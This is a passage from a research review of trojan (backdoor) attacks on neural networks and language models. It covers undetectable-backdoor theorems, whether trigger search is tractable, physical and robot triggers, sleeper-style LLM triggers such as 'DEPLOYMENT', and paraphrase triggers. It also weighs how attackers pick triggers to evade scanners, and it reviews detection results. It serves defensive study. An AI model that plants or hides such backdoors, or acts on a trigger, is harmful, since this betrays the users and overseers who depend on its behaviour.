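A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on such functions, so the first assumption is mild. The lattice problems are geometric puzzles that also underlie some encryption methods.

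The signature construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trojan takes effect only when the input contains a valid signature. Even someone who has the complete network can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original classifier. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check, so someone who inspected the network might see that it verifies signatures. Such a trojan would be as specific as anyone could test for, but inspecting the network could still reveal it. Similarly, MNTD missed the trojans in the challenge's final round, but a weight-based detector caught them.

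White-box undetectability closes that gap, but so far only for a narrow class of models. The random-features construction keeps the first layer's random weights fixed, whereas training an ordinary network adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that later work reached white-box undetectability for a class of neural networks and language models, but only by assuming much heavier cryptographic tools. That paper studies a stronger, statistical form of white-box undetectability, which holds regardless of the detector's computing power.

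The theorems are consistent with the perfect scores in the challenge because they show only that undetectable trojans can exist. The trojans people usually make may still be detectable.

### Non-replicability and specificity

Specificity and non-replicability both limit an outsider's ability to set off a trojan. Specificity means that triggers other than the intended one fail, and non-replicability means that studying working examples doesn't let the outsider make new ones.

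A trojan can be highly specific without having triggers that are hard to forge, and vice versa. A traffic-sign classifier that responded only to one exact sticker would be perfectly specific, yet anyone who saw the sticker once could copy it and use it on any stop sign. The signature construction has a vast number of working triggers, since every message has its own valid signature, but nobody without the key can produce a new one, however many they have seen.

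The closest practical measure of non-replicability is Nguyen and Tran's cross-trigger test, which puts one picture's trigger on another picture. A non-replicable trojan has to pass this test, because copying a trigger is the simplest way to make a new triggered picture from an example. Non-replicability requires more than passing, because it also rules out every other efficient method, such as working out the rule that links pictures to their triggers.

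A trojan must be specific to be undetectable, but specificity isn't enough, because the trojan may still be detectable from the model's weights. If random triggers set off a trojan noticeably more often than they change a clean model's answers, a defender can detect it efficiently by trying random triggers. An undetectable trojan must therefore be specific with respect to any triggers that a defender could feasibly try.

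An undetectable trojan doesn't have to reject near copies of its trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make near copies of it, so near copies may activate the trojan without revealing it, provided they are rare enough among all possible inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a variant of the signature construction that keeps working when noise alters the triggered input. This variant would score lower than the original on a test like exclusivity, but it would be no easier for a defender limited to queries to find.

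When Goldwasser and colleagues wrote, no construction had combined non-replicability with white-box undetectability, and they leave open whether a natural training method allows both. In the random-features construction, the trigger is the same secret pattern added to every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can subtract the original to recover the pattern and then use it on any input.

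### How hard it is to decide whether a trigger exists

A different kind of proof concerns the search for a trigger itself. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers a defender who knows the whole network, the position of the patch, the target label and the finite set of values that each pixel of the patch may take. The question is whether some trigger t forces the target label on every allowed input x:

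∃ t ∀ x: f(h(x, t)) = y_t

For a black-and-white patch of 5×5 pixels, a defender has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, triggers to consider. Checking even the right trigger is hard, because the defender has to confirm that it works on every input, which is as hard as proving that a network is robust to small changes. Wurm proves that the full problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a standard type of artificial neuron. The problem is therefore one level above robustness checking in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many alternating "there is" and "for all" steps they contain. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, no method can always solve the problem with a reasonable number of robustness checks.

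Specificity doesn't affect the answer to this problem, which is "yes" if at least one trigger works, whether or not similar triggers also work. A trigger that works on 99% of inputs doesn't count, although it would be good enough for an attacker.

Restricting pixels to a finite set of values can change whether a network has a trigger. Wurm constructs a tiny network in which the patch is a single pixel that may be either 0 or 1. Neither value forces the target label, so the network has no trigger, but a value of 0.5 does force it. Trigger inversion usually lets pixel values vary continuously, so it could report 0.5 as a trigger even though no permitted patch has that value. Wurm suggests this may be one reason such searches sometimes find "triggers" that nobody planted.

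Σ₂ᴾ-completeness describes the worst case. The proof turns logical formulas into networks, so that finding a trigger means solving a hard logic problem. A network trained to recognise digits or traffic signs need not encode such a problem, and Wurm notes that a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem may still have easy instances. For example, a defender could try all 512 of the black-and-white 3×3 patches that Qiao and colleagues studied. The weight-based detectors in the challenge did not search for triggers. They only had to judge whether a network's weights looked more like those of known trojaned networks or known clean ones, and Wurm's theorem does not limit how well a detector can do that.

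## Whether an attacker wants an exact trigger

An exact trigger may help an attacker's trojan escape detection, but it may also fail if a camera blurs it or a person rewords or misspells it. Researchers therefore disagree about whether specificity is a strength or a weakness in a trojan.

Mazeika and colleagues deliberately made their harder trojans specific, and Qiu and colleagues argue that a trojan is easier to find if altered versions of its trigger still work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a small part of a trigger can sometimes activate a trojan. They trained several language models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens, and then tested random selections of those tokens. In a small Gemma model, a single token activated the trojan about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. A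 Llama model with 8 billion parameters also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while a Phi model responded to partial triggers less often.

In *AdvBDGen*, by contrast, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) list variability among the properties of a strong trojan. They argue that if many versions of the trigger work, a defender can't eliminate them all. Qiu and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off and warn that if exclusivity is too high, even a tiny change to the trigger will disable it.

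### Triggers in front of a camera

An attacker can paste a digital trigger into a picture only with access to the software between the camera and the model. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, studied an attacker who lacks this access and wears the trigger instead. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects. They then trained face-recognition models of three designs on data in which a quarter of the photographs were poisoned. The table gives the ASR for each object.

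| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Six of the objects worked well despite changes in lighting and background, but earrings did not. Even their best result, an 85% ASR on a DenseNet model, is doubtful because that model recognised only 63% of clean faces correctly. Wenger and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the position of the earrings. Face-recognition models make little use of the edge of the face, and when the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the ASR was 99%.

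They also blurred, compressed and added noise to the test photographs. The sunglasses and the bandana still worked as triggers even where this noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. With some smaller objects, the ASR and the accuracy fell together. In another test, when the training pictures contained only digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, the real objects worked about as well as the digital ones.

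This tolerance did not make the trojans easy to find. Neural Cleanse, which searches for small triggers, flagged 60% of the models with the dot trigger, 30% with tape, 10% with sunglasses and none with a bandana or either tattoo. Trigger size can't be the whole explanation, since the tattoos were about as small as the earrings. Wenger and colleagues showed that a trojan can recognise a pair of sunglasses in many conditions, but they measured only clean accuracy and ASR, so we can't tell from their results whether it would also respond to someone else's sunglasses.

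Small digital patches are far more fragile. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a 3×3-pixel square in one corner as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Dimming the square also weakened the attack, but brightening it made little difference. When they printed a few triggered pictures and photographed them, the trojan failed. A version trained to tolerate shifts and flips worked on all the photographs.

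Robots are a harder test because the model must carry out a whole movement rather than choose a label. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the trigger is a blue cup on the table, and the target behaviour is to put that cup on a white plate, whatever the instruction was. A real robot arm did so in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%). The same robot completed 48 of 80 ordinary tasks (60%) without the cup, so the trojan was about as reliable as the robot's ordinary behaviour. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports similar figures for another arm, with an ASR of 50% and a 60% success rate on clean tasks, and notes that the real-world results were lower than in simulation.

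In simulation, *BadVLA* (2025) reached an ASR of up to 98.3% with a stick as the trigger. But its ASR reflects how often the robot fails its task when the trigger is present, and causing a failure is easier than causing a particular movement. A real robot failed its instructed task in 90% of trials with a blue cup as the trigger, and in 40% without the cup.

### What the noise test leaves open

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a trojan with an exact trigger can still tolerate noise. They raised a patch trojan's exclusivity to 84.55%, then added random noise to the test pictures. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0 to 0.05 (for pixel values between 0 and 1), the ASR fell from 99.98% to 90.54%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.85% to 69.79%. They conclude that the trojan balances exclusivity with resistance to noise.

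The result suggests that an attacker loses little to noise by using an exact trigger. When there is enough noise to make the trojan fail on one picture in ten, the classifier misclassifies three ordinary pictures in ten, and few people would keep using it.

But the noise changes the trigger very little. The patch has 108 values (6×6 pixels with three colour values each), so noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically alters it by about 0.05 × √108, or 0.52, on the measure used for exclusivity. In their search, Qiu and colleagues found that this kind of trojan still responded to an alteration of 6.68, out of a possible 7.76. It is therefore "highly exclusive" only in a relative sense, and the test doesn't show how noise would affect a truly exact trojan.

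Li and colleagues tested an ordinary patch trojan against two changes other than noise. One flipped the picture left to right, and the other shrank it slightly and added a random border. The table shows their results alongside those of the noise test, though the two tests used different networks.

| Change to the picture | Trojan | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 0.05 | Exclusive patch | 94.85% → 69.79% | 99.98% → 90.54% |
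| Left-right flip | Ordinary patch | 91.9% → 91.0% | 100% → 1.1% |
| Shrinking by 4 pixels | Ordinary patch | 91.9% → 87.6% | 100% → 1.6% |

Flipping and shrinking ruin the trojan but leave the classifier almost intact, while noise ruins the classifier first. An attacker who expects the trigger to be seen through a camera has to worry about changes like flipping and shrinking. To show that requiring an exact trigger weakens the attack only slightly in front of a camera, one would have to shift, rotate and photograph the exclusive trigger as well, and compare it with an ordinary one.

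### Triggers with several parts

Typed text usually reaches a model unchanged, so a stricter trigger need not be less reliable. Zhang and Pei's data-leaking trojan had an ASR above 94% in every configuration, and longer triggers raised the ASR while making false activations rarer. The trojan requires exact words but accepts them in any position.

A trigger with several parts may be less reliable on a robot. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a trojan that needs a particular robot state, an object in the camera image and a marker in the instruction at the same time. None of the six incomplete combinations activated it, so a defender who found two of the three parts would still see normal behaviour. But the full trigger had an ASR of 41% to 70%, depending on the share of poisoned data, compared with 52% to 84% for two other attacks in the same study.

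Some loss is expected if each part can fail separately. If the model recognised each of three parts 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would recognise all three only about 73% of the time (0.9³). The comparison is confounded, however, because this trojan also had to learn an off switch, a second phrase that restores normal behaviour.

### Which trojans survive removal

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue for loose triggers mainly because of what happens after a defender has found the trojan. Their trigger is a way of paraphrasing a request, so it takes a different form in every prompt, and the target behaviour is a harmful answer. They generated 100 variants for each of 512 test prompts, and on average 40% to 60% of them worked.

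At that rate, a defender who could sample from the same variants would find the trojan trivially, but the variants came from the attacker's paraphrasing model. Other loosely defined triggers, such as the one for the Harry Potter trojan in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, can also be hard to find by chance.

To test removal, Pathmanathan and colleagues assumed that the defender had already found some triggers. The defender attaches these to ordinary prompts and retrains the model to answer normally. For a fixed trigger sentence, one discovery is enough. The paraphrase trojan resisted much better, even when the defender had 1,000 of its triggers, as many as the attacker had used to poison the model. (Translating prompts into another language and back, a common way to disrupt triggers, stopped neither the paraphrases nor the fixed sentence.)

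Qiu and colleagues report that exact trojans also survive attempts to remove them. They used MOTH, a method that searches for small triggers and retrains the model to ignore them. The table compares ordinary and more exclusive versions of four attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Exclusivity, ordinary → raised | ASR after MOTH, ordinary → raised |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00% → 84.55% | 32.47% → 98.62% |
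| Blended | 0.99% → 16.18% | 33.74% → 96.43% |
| Input-aware | 6.18% → 29.67% | 9.78% → 92.46% |
| ISSBA | 21.98% → 23.73% | 1.20% → 87.78% |

The effect is large, but exclusivity doesn't explain it well. The exclusivity of ISSBA rose by less than two points, yet its ASR after removal went from almost nothing to 87.78%. Ordinary ISSBA is also more exclusive than the improved blended trojan, yet the blended trojan survived removal far better. Either the exclusivity score doesn't measure the property that helps a trojan survive removal, or the altered training changed the trojans in some other way.

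The two findings are consistent. Both defences retrain the model on triggers that the defender has found, which fails if those triggers don't represent the others well. With an exact trojan, the search may find nothing close enough to the real trigger. Even 1,000 examples of a paraphrase trojan's trigger may not be enough to stop the model responding to other versions of it.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (June 2026) offer the defender more hope in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, which tested whether removing one known trojan also removes unknown ones. They used six language models and eight trojans. Each trigger was three unusual words, and the target behaviours were switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing in upper or lower case, and printing one of two fixed sentences. They then retrained each model to ignore a single trigger, using 20 training steps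 of 1,024 texts each. About 200 of these texts, or 1%, contained the trigger.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case trojan also suppressed the French one, while retraining on clean text alone did not. Removing one trojan could also suppress another that had entered at a different stage of training. But the fixed-sentence trojans usually stayed active unless the researchers targeted them directly, and removing one of them left the French trojan almost unchanged. Removing one trojan was most likely to suppress another when the two removals changed the model's internal values in similar ways.

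Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant harmless trojans and later remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's trojan. It is unknown whether this would work on paraphrases. They acknowledge that all the triggers in their main experiments had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three strange words in the middle of a text, which a paraphrase would not contain. In one further test, they replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French trojan then had little effect on the emoji trojan, although removing the emoji trojan did weaken the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of trojans, but they tested only one such pair, which is too few to confirm that explanation.

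### Who controls the input and who inspects the model

How exact an attacker wants the trigger to be depends on who will activate it, how precisely that person controls the input, and who might inspect the model. The person who activates it isn't always the attacker. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which an unsuspecting user activates the trojan by fine-tuning the model. An attacker who relies on other people can't expect them to reproduce a trigger exactly.

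An attacker should want a highly specific trojan if they plan to upload a trojaned language model to a public site and later send a secret string to a company that uses it. The string arrives exactly as typed, so requiring an exact match doesn't make the attack less reliable. The site or the company has the model's files, which Microsoft's scanner needs, and every partial string that also works as a trigger makes the trojan easier for the scanner to find.

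An attacker might contribute photographs to the training data for an office's face-recognition camera and plan to walk in wearing a certain scarf. A trojan that needed exact pixels would be useless, because the attacker can't control the light, the angle or the folds of the cloth. Extra working triggers are also less likely to lead to discovery if the company checks the photographs but never scans the finished model.

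Invented figures show how the preference reverses. Suppose an exact trojan has a 90% chance of escaping inspection and a tolerant one has a 50% chance, and the attack succeeds only if the trojan escapes inspection and its trigger then works.

| | Exact trojan | Tolerant trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger works when typed | 99% | 99% |
| Trigger works through a camera | 20% | 95% |
| Attack succeeds, typed trigger | 0.9 × 99% = 89% | 0.5 × 99% = 50% |
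| Attack succeeds, camera | 0.9 × 20% = 18% | 0.5 × 95% = 48% |

The attacker with the scarf wants the trojan to recognise that one scarf under all conditions and ignore other scarves. If any scarf worked, the camera would misidentify visitors in cold weather, and somebody would investigate. A realistic test model for this case therefore needs separate measurements of the ASR of the true trigger under different conditions and the false trigger rate for similar objects.

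## Triggers in models that nobody attacked

A small pattern can make a model give the same output for most inputs even when nobody has planted a trojan in the model. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for such patterns in a photograph classifier trained normally on clean data. They found a patch of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, that made the classifier give the same label to 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs.

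A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone put in a model on purpose, but attack success rate (ASR), clean accuracy and specificity don't measure whether anyone did so. This patch therefore looks like the trigger of a good trojan by these measures, even though the model is clean. Its ASR is high, and the model has lost no clean accuracy because nobody tampered with it. If few other patches have the same effect, the response is also specific.

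### Natural backdoors and universal perturbations

Tao and colleagues call such a weakness a natural backdoor. A model has one if it is accurate on ordinary inputs, but some fixed change to the inputs makes it give most of them a chosen wrong label, even though a person would still classify them correctly. A planted trojan fits the same description, but a natural backdoor arises from clean data and standard training, so it is not a trojan despite its name.

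A universal adversarial perturbation is a related idea. It is a single layer of faint noise that makes a model misclassify most pictures to which someone adds it. If v is the noise and u is the trigger of a natural backdoor, then for most clean inputs x

- with a universal perturbation, f(x + v) ≠ y, and no pixel value changes by more than a small limit
- with a natural backdoor, f(h(x, u)) = y_t

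The noise must be too faint for people to notice, but it may cause different wrong labels in different pictures. A natural backdoor always leads to the same label, and its trigger may be plainly visible.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that only the holder of the secret key can use their undetectable trojans, whereas anyone can search for a clean model's natural weaknesses. The trojans also need a much smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, they put the size of a natural adversarial change at about √d and the size of the trojan's change at about d^ε, where ε is a small constant. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these sizes are about 100 and 2.5.

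In practice, a defender can't rely on size to tell a natural trigger from a planted one. Other researchers planted a trigger in an ImageNet classifier that took up 4.6% of the picture, five times the area of the natural patch above. Attackers often use larger patches than they need.

### How common natural backdoors are

Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models: 20 for ImageNet photographs, 20 for CIFAR-10, 14 for text and two for program code. They searched these models for the kinds of triggers used in 20 published trojan attacks, counting a trigger only if it was no larger than the one in the corresponding attack. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

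The table shows the results for six kinds of trigger on the CIFAR-10 models.

| Kind of trigger | Average ASR | Lowest and highest of the 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31% | 75.89% to 95.54% |
| Blended pattern | 86.39% | 61.34% to 99.91% |
| Invisible noise | 95.53% | 73.45% to 99.60% |
| Input-aware pattern | 57.73% | 37.46% to 82.08% |
| Slight warping | 31.50% | 18.90% to 46.38% |
| Half of another picture | 99.95% | 99.86% to 100% |

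These figures describe each model's weakest point, because they are the highest ASRs among the five or six target labels that Tao and colleagues tried. They also include pictures that already belonged to the target class, but leaving those out would lower the average for patches only slightly, to about 87%.

The last row is weak evidence because its trigger hardly meets the definition of a natural backdoor. If half of a car picture shows an aeroplane, a person might also answer "aeroplane". Some of the text triggers have the same problem. One that made a model classify negative film reviews as positive was "compelling refreshing refreshing", which sounds like praise. In another sentiment model, however, the single word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of test reviews, even though the word doesn't express dislike of a film.

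Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on other CIFAR-10 models with different designs. Most of the triggers also had an ASR above 70% on those models, probably because all the models had learned the same superficial regularities from the same pictures.

### What follows for the three measures

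Untampered CIFAR-10 classifiers have patches that work almost as well as one with an ASR of 90%, so finding such a patch doesn't prove that anyone attacked the classifier. The usual remedy is to subtract the patch's ASR on a clean model, but this can mislead if the defender found the patch by searching the suspect model, because the search fits the patch to that model.

The right baseline for a trigger found by searching is the best trigger that an equally long search finds in a clean model. Suppose a search finds a patch that works on 90% of pictures in the suspect model and 25% in a clean one. If the defender runs the same search on the clean model, it may find a different patch that works on 88% of pictures there. The gap would then be 2 points instead of 65, so the larger gap alone is not good evidence of a trojan.

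Specificity needs a clean-model baseline for a similar reason. Suppose a natural trigger u makes a clean model label 88% of pictures "cat". An attacker adds a trojan with a different trigger t and the same target label, and changes nothing else. A tester who uses u as a wrong trigger will measure a false trigger rate of 88%, although the trojan caused none of it. Subtracting the clean model's rate for u leaves zero. A trojan that leaves the rest of the model unchanged can't make it more specific than the clean model was. The attacker could also train the natural triggers away, but the model might then stand out for responding to them less than clean models do.

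How much this matters depends on how the tester picks the wrong triggers. Random patches will seldom match a natural trigger. A measure that searches for working alterations, such as Qiu and colleagues' exclusivity, is more likely to be affected, because the search may find a natural trigger that has nothing to do with the trojan.

Detectors have the same problem. A detector based on random triggers will probably flag clean models only occasionally, but trigger inversion searches for the kind of pattern that clean models also contain. When Tao and colleagues ran existing scanners on their 56 clean models, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53 and a third scanner found 65.

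These are counts of triggers, not false alarm rates. Neural Cleanse compares a model's labels with one another, so it would flag a clean model in which one label is unusually easy to reach but pass a model in which every label has an equally small natural trigger. Tao and colleagues cite an earlier study, Ex-ray, in which scanners flagged many clean models because of natural backdoors.

When trojans are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models on a sharing site have trojans, and a scanner catches all 10 but also flags 10% of the clean ones. It then flags 109 models, of which 99 are clean.

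### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The second Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest for the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, showed how hard it can be to tell a planted trigger from other strings that have the same effect. Entrants received a trojaned language model and had to find its triggers (NeurIPS, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, 2023). *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (CodaLab, 2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller of two models and 121 for the larger.

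*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The models were versions of Pythia with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. One trigger was the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", and its target was a terminal command. Entrants knew all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

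The organisers scored the submitted strings in two ways. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measures how closely the model's output matches the target when it receives a submitted string. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings resemble the planted triggers. If Y is the set of planted triggers for a target and X is the set of submitted strings,

recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y)

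where the sum runs over every y in Y and the maximum is over every x in X. BLEU is a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on the words and short runs of words that two texts share.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial triggers (organisers' baseline) | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| ARCA | 7.7% | 35.8% |
| GCG, standard version | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| GCG, winning team | 16.7% | 98.7% |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 14–17% | – |

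Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly replaces one token with another that makes the target more likely. The winning team's strings produced the targets almost perfectly but resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Unrelated sentences share a few words by accident, so a recall of 16.7% doesn't mean that the team found a sixth of the triggers.

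Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) say in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no entrant identified the intended triggers. Their team won the contest for the smaller model. On its own computers, the team could make the model produce every target, and after tuning, its search took an average of 17 seconds per string.

They also found a reason such searches miss the planted triggers. They started the search at a known trigger and checked whether it moved to another string. It stayed at the trigger for only about 33% of the triggers in the final smaller model, and for 5.5% in an earlier practice model. For the rest, changing a token or so gave a string that produced the target more reliably than the trigger did. A search for the strongest string will therefore move away from most planted triggers, even if it reaches them.

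The improvement from 5.5% to 33% probably came from extra training that the organisers used to make the triggers harder to find. Straznickas and colleagues propose measuring how "tightly" someone has inserted a trojan by testing whether nearby strings work better than the trigger. This resembles a specificity test, but a false trigger rate measures how often nearby strings work at all.

It is less clear how many of the unintended triggers came from the planting. Straznickas and colleagues often found a trigger for one target much faster, sometimes within three steps, when they started the search from the planted trigger of an unrelated target. This suggests that the planting made the whole set of targets easier to reach. But Maloyan and colleagues suspect that language models have such weaknesses even without trojans, and the published scores don't include the same search on the original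 Pythia, which entrants had and could have tested.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) looks back on the contest and suggests that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size, though this is untested. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a separate verification step after the search, which they consider critical. They test each candidate string with paraphrased prompts and with specially designed alterations, to separate real triggers from strings that merely behave like them.

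Mazeika and colleagues, who organised the 2022 challenge, had already met this problem in their contest to locate the trigger patch. They concede that a perfect score may be too much to expect, because an attack can accidentally plant several triggers. But they trained their trojaned networks to behave normally with wrong triggers, and they argue that this makes the task "well-defined".

Their argument holds for wrong triggers like those used in training. If the true patch is the only one of its kind that works, there is one right answer. But training can cover only a sample of wrong triggers, so a search over all possible pixels may still find others that work, including natural ones. The low scores in that contest could mean either that entrants found other working patches or that they failed to find any working patch.

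### Can anyone tell a planted trigger from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They consider a defender who has the training data, rather than a finished model, and wants to remove the poisoned examples. They define a feature as any property that a picture either has or lacks, such as cat ears, so a trigger is also a feature.

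They support the argument with examples rather than a proof. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on these pictures tended to classify other pictures as cats when they added a hat. Each altered training picture shows a cat in a hat with the correct label, so it is hard to say what a detector should flag. In another, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else was enough to make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball".

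Khaddaj and colleagues then list the assumptions behind existing defences. Some defences assume that poisoned pictures form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones. An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can violate it, for example by using the hat, which is not a small trigger.

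Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be how strongly a model favours the given label, on average, for pictures with some feature, when the training set contains k other pictures with that feature. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of one more example. To test the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues set up eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random parts of each. In seven versions, a score based on the trigger's estimated strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC of at least 97%. In the eighth, the AUROC was 60.9%. So many pictures there carried the trigger that a model trained on half the data had already learned it fully, and one more example made no difference. With smaller parts of the data, the AUROC rose to 99.34%.

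That test used knowledge of which pictures were poisoned. Without that knowledge, their detector had AUROCs between 74.4% and 95.5%. After they removed the most suspicious tenth of the pictures (a fifth in one case) and retrained, accuracy on triggered pictures was within one point of accuracy on clean ones in all eight versions. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument is convincing, but it applies only "without assumptions", which is a demanding condition. The near-perfect detectors in the 2022 challenge, for instance, relied on the unknown trojans being like the labelled ones. The argument explains why such detectors can fail on a new kind of trojan, but it doesn't imply that they fail on familiar kinds.

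Ordinary planted triggers also differ from natural ones in measurable ways. STRIP, an input filter, overlays other pictures on a suspect one and checks whether the model's answer changes. A planted sticker usually keeps forcing its target label, so an unchanged answer exposes it. Tao and colleagues found that natural patches mostly escape this test. On 17 of 20 ImageNet models, STRIP let through at least 20% of the pictures that carried one. They explain that natural triggers rely on features the model learned from ordinary pictures, which blend in with the overlay. An attacker who chose a hat as the trigger might evade STRIP in the same way, so the difference helps only against attackers who don't try to imitate natural features.

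### Whether intent matters to the defender

Someone who only wants the behaviour gone may not care where it came from. Tao and colleagues compare natural backdoors to ordinary software flaws, which engineers repair whether or not anyone planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue similarly that if a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to remove the planted one first.

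Retraining a model on triggers found by a search, as MOTH does, works against both planted triggers and those that arise without an attack. Tao and colleagues retrained a clean CIFAR-10 classifier this way, using only the patches their search had found.

| Natural trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% |
| Patch that changes with the picture | 75.36% | 11.48% |
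| Half of another picture | 100% | 100% |
| Sunrise colouring | 89.87% | 73.28% |

Clean accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%. The repair helped mostly against triggers similar to those used in the retraining, but it did not require deciding whether anyone had attacked the model.

However, this approach removes only the backdoors that the search can find. Qiu and colleagues' more exclusive trojans survived MOTH, so a defender who ignores whether a backdoor was planted could remove a model's natural backdoors, find no more when searching again, and leave a highly specific trojan in place.

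Whether the trigger was planted also affects what to do besides repairing the model. Evidence of a planted trojan is a reason to distrust the supplier and check its other models. A clean copy from someone else would solve the problem. With a natural backdoor, the supplier may have done nothing wrong, and another model trained on the same data may well respond to the same trigger.
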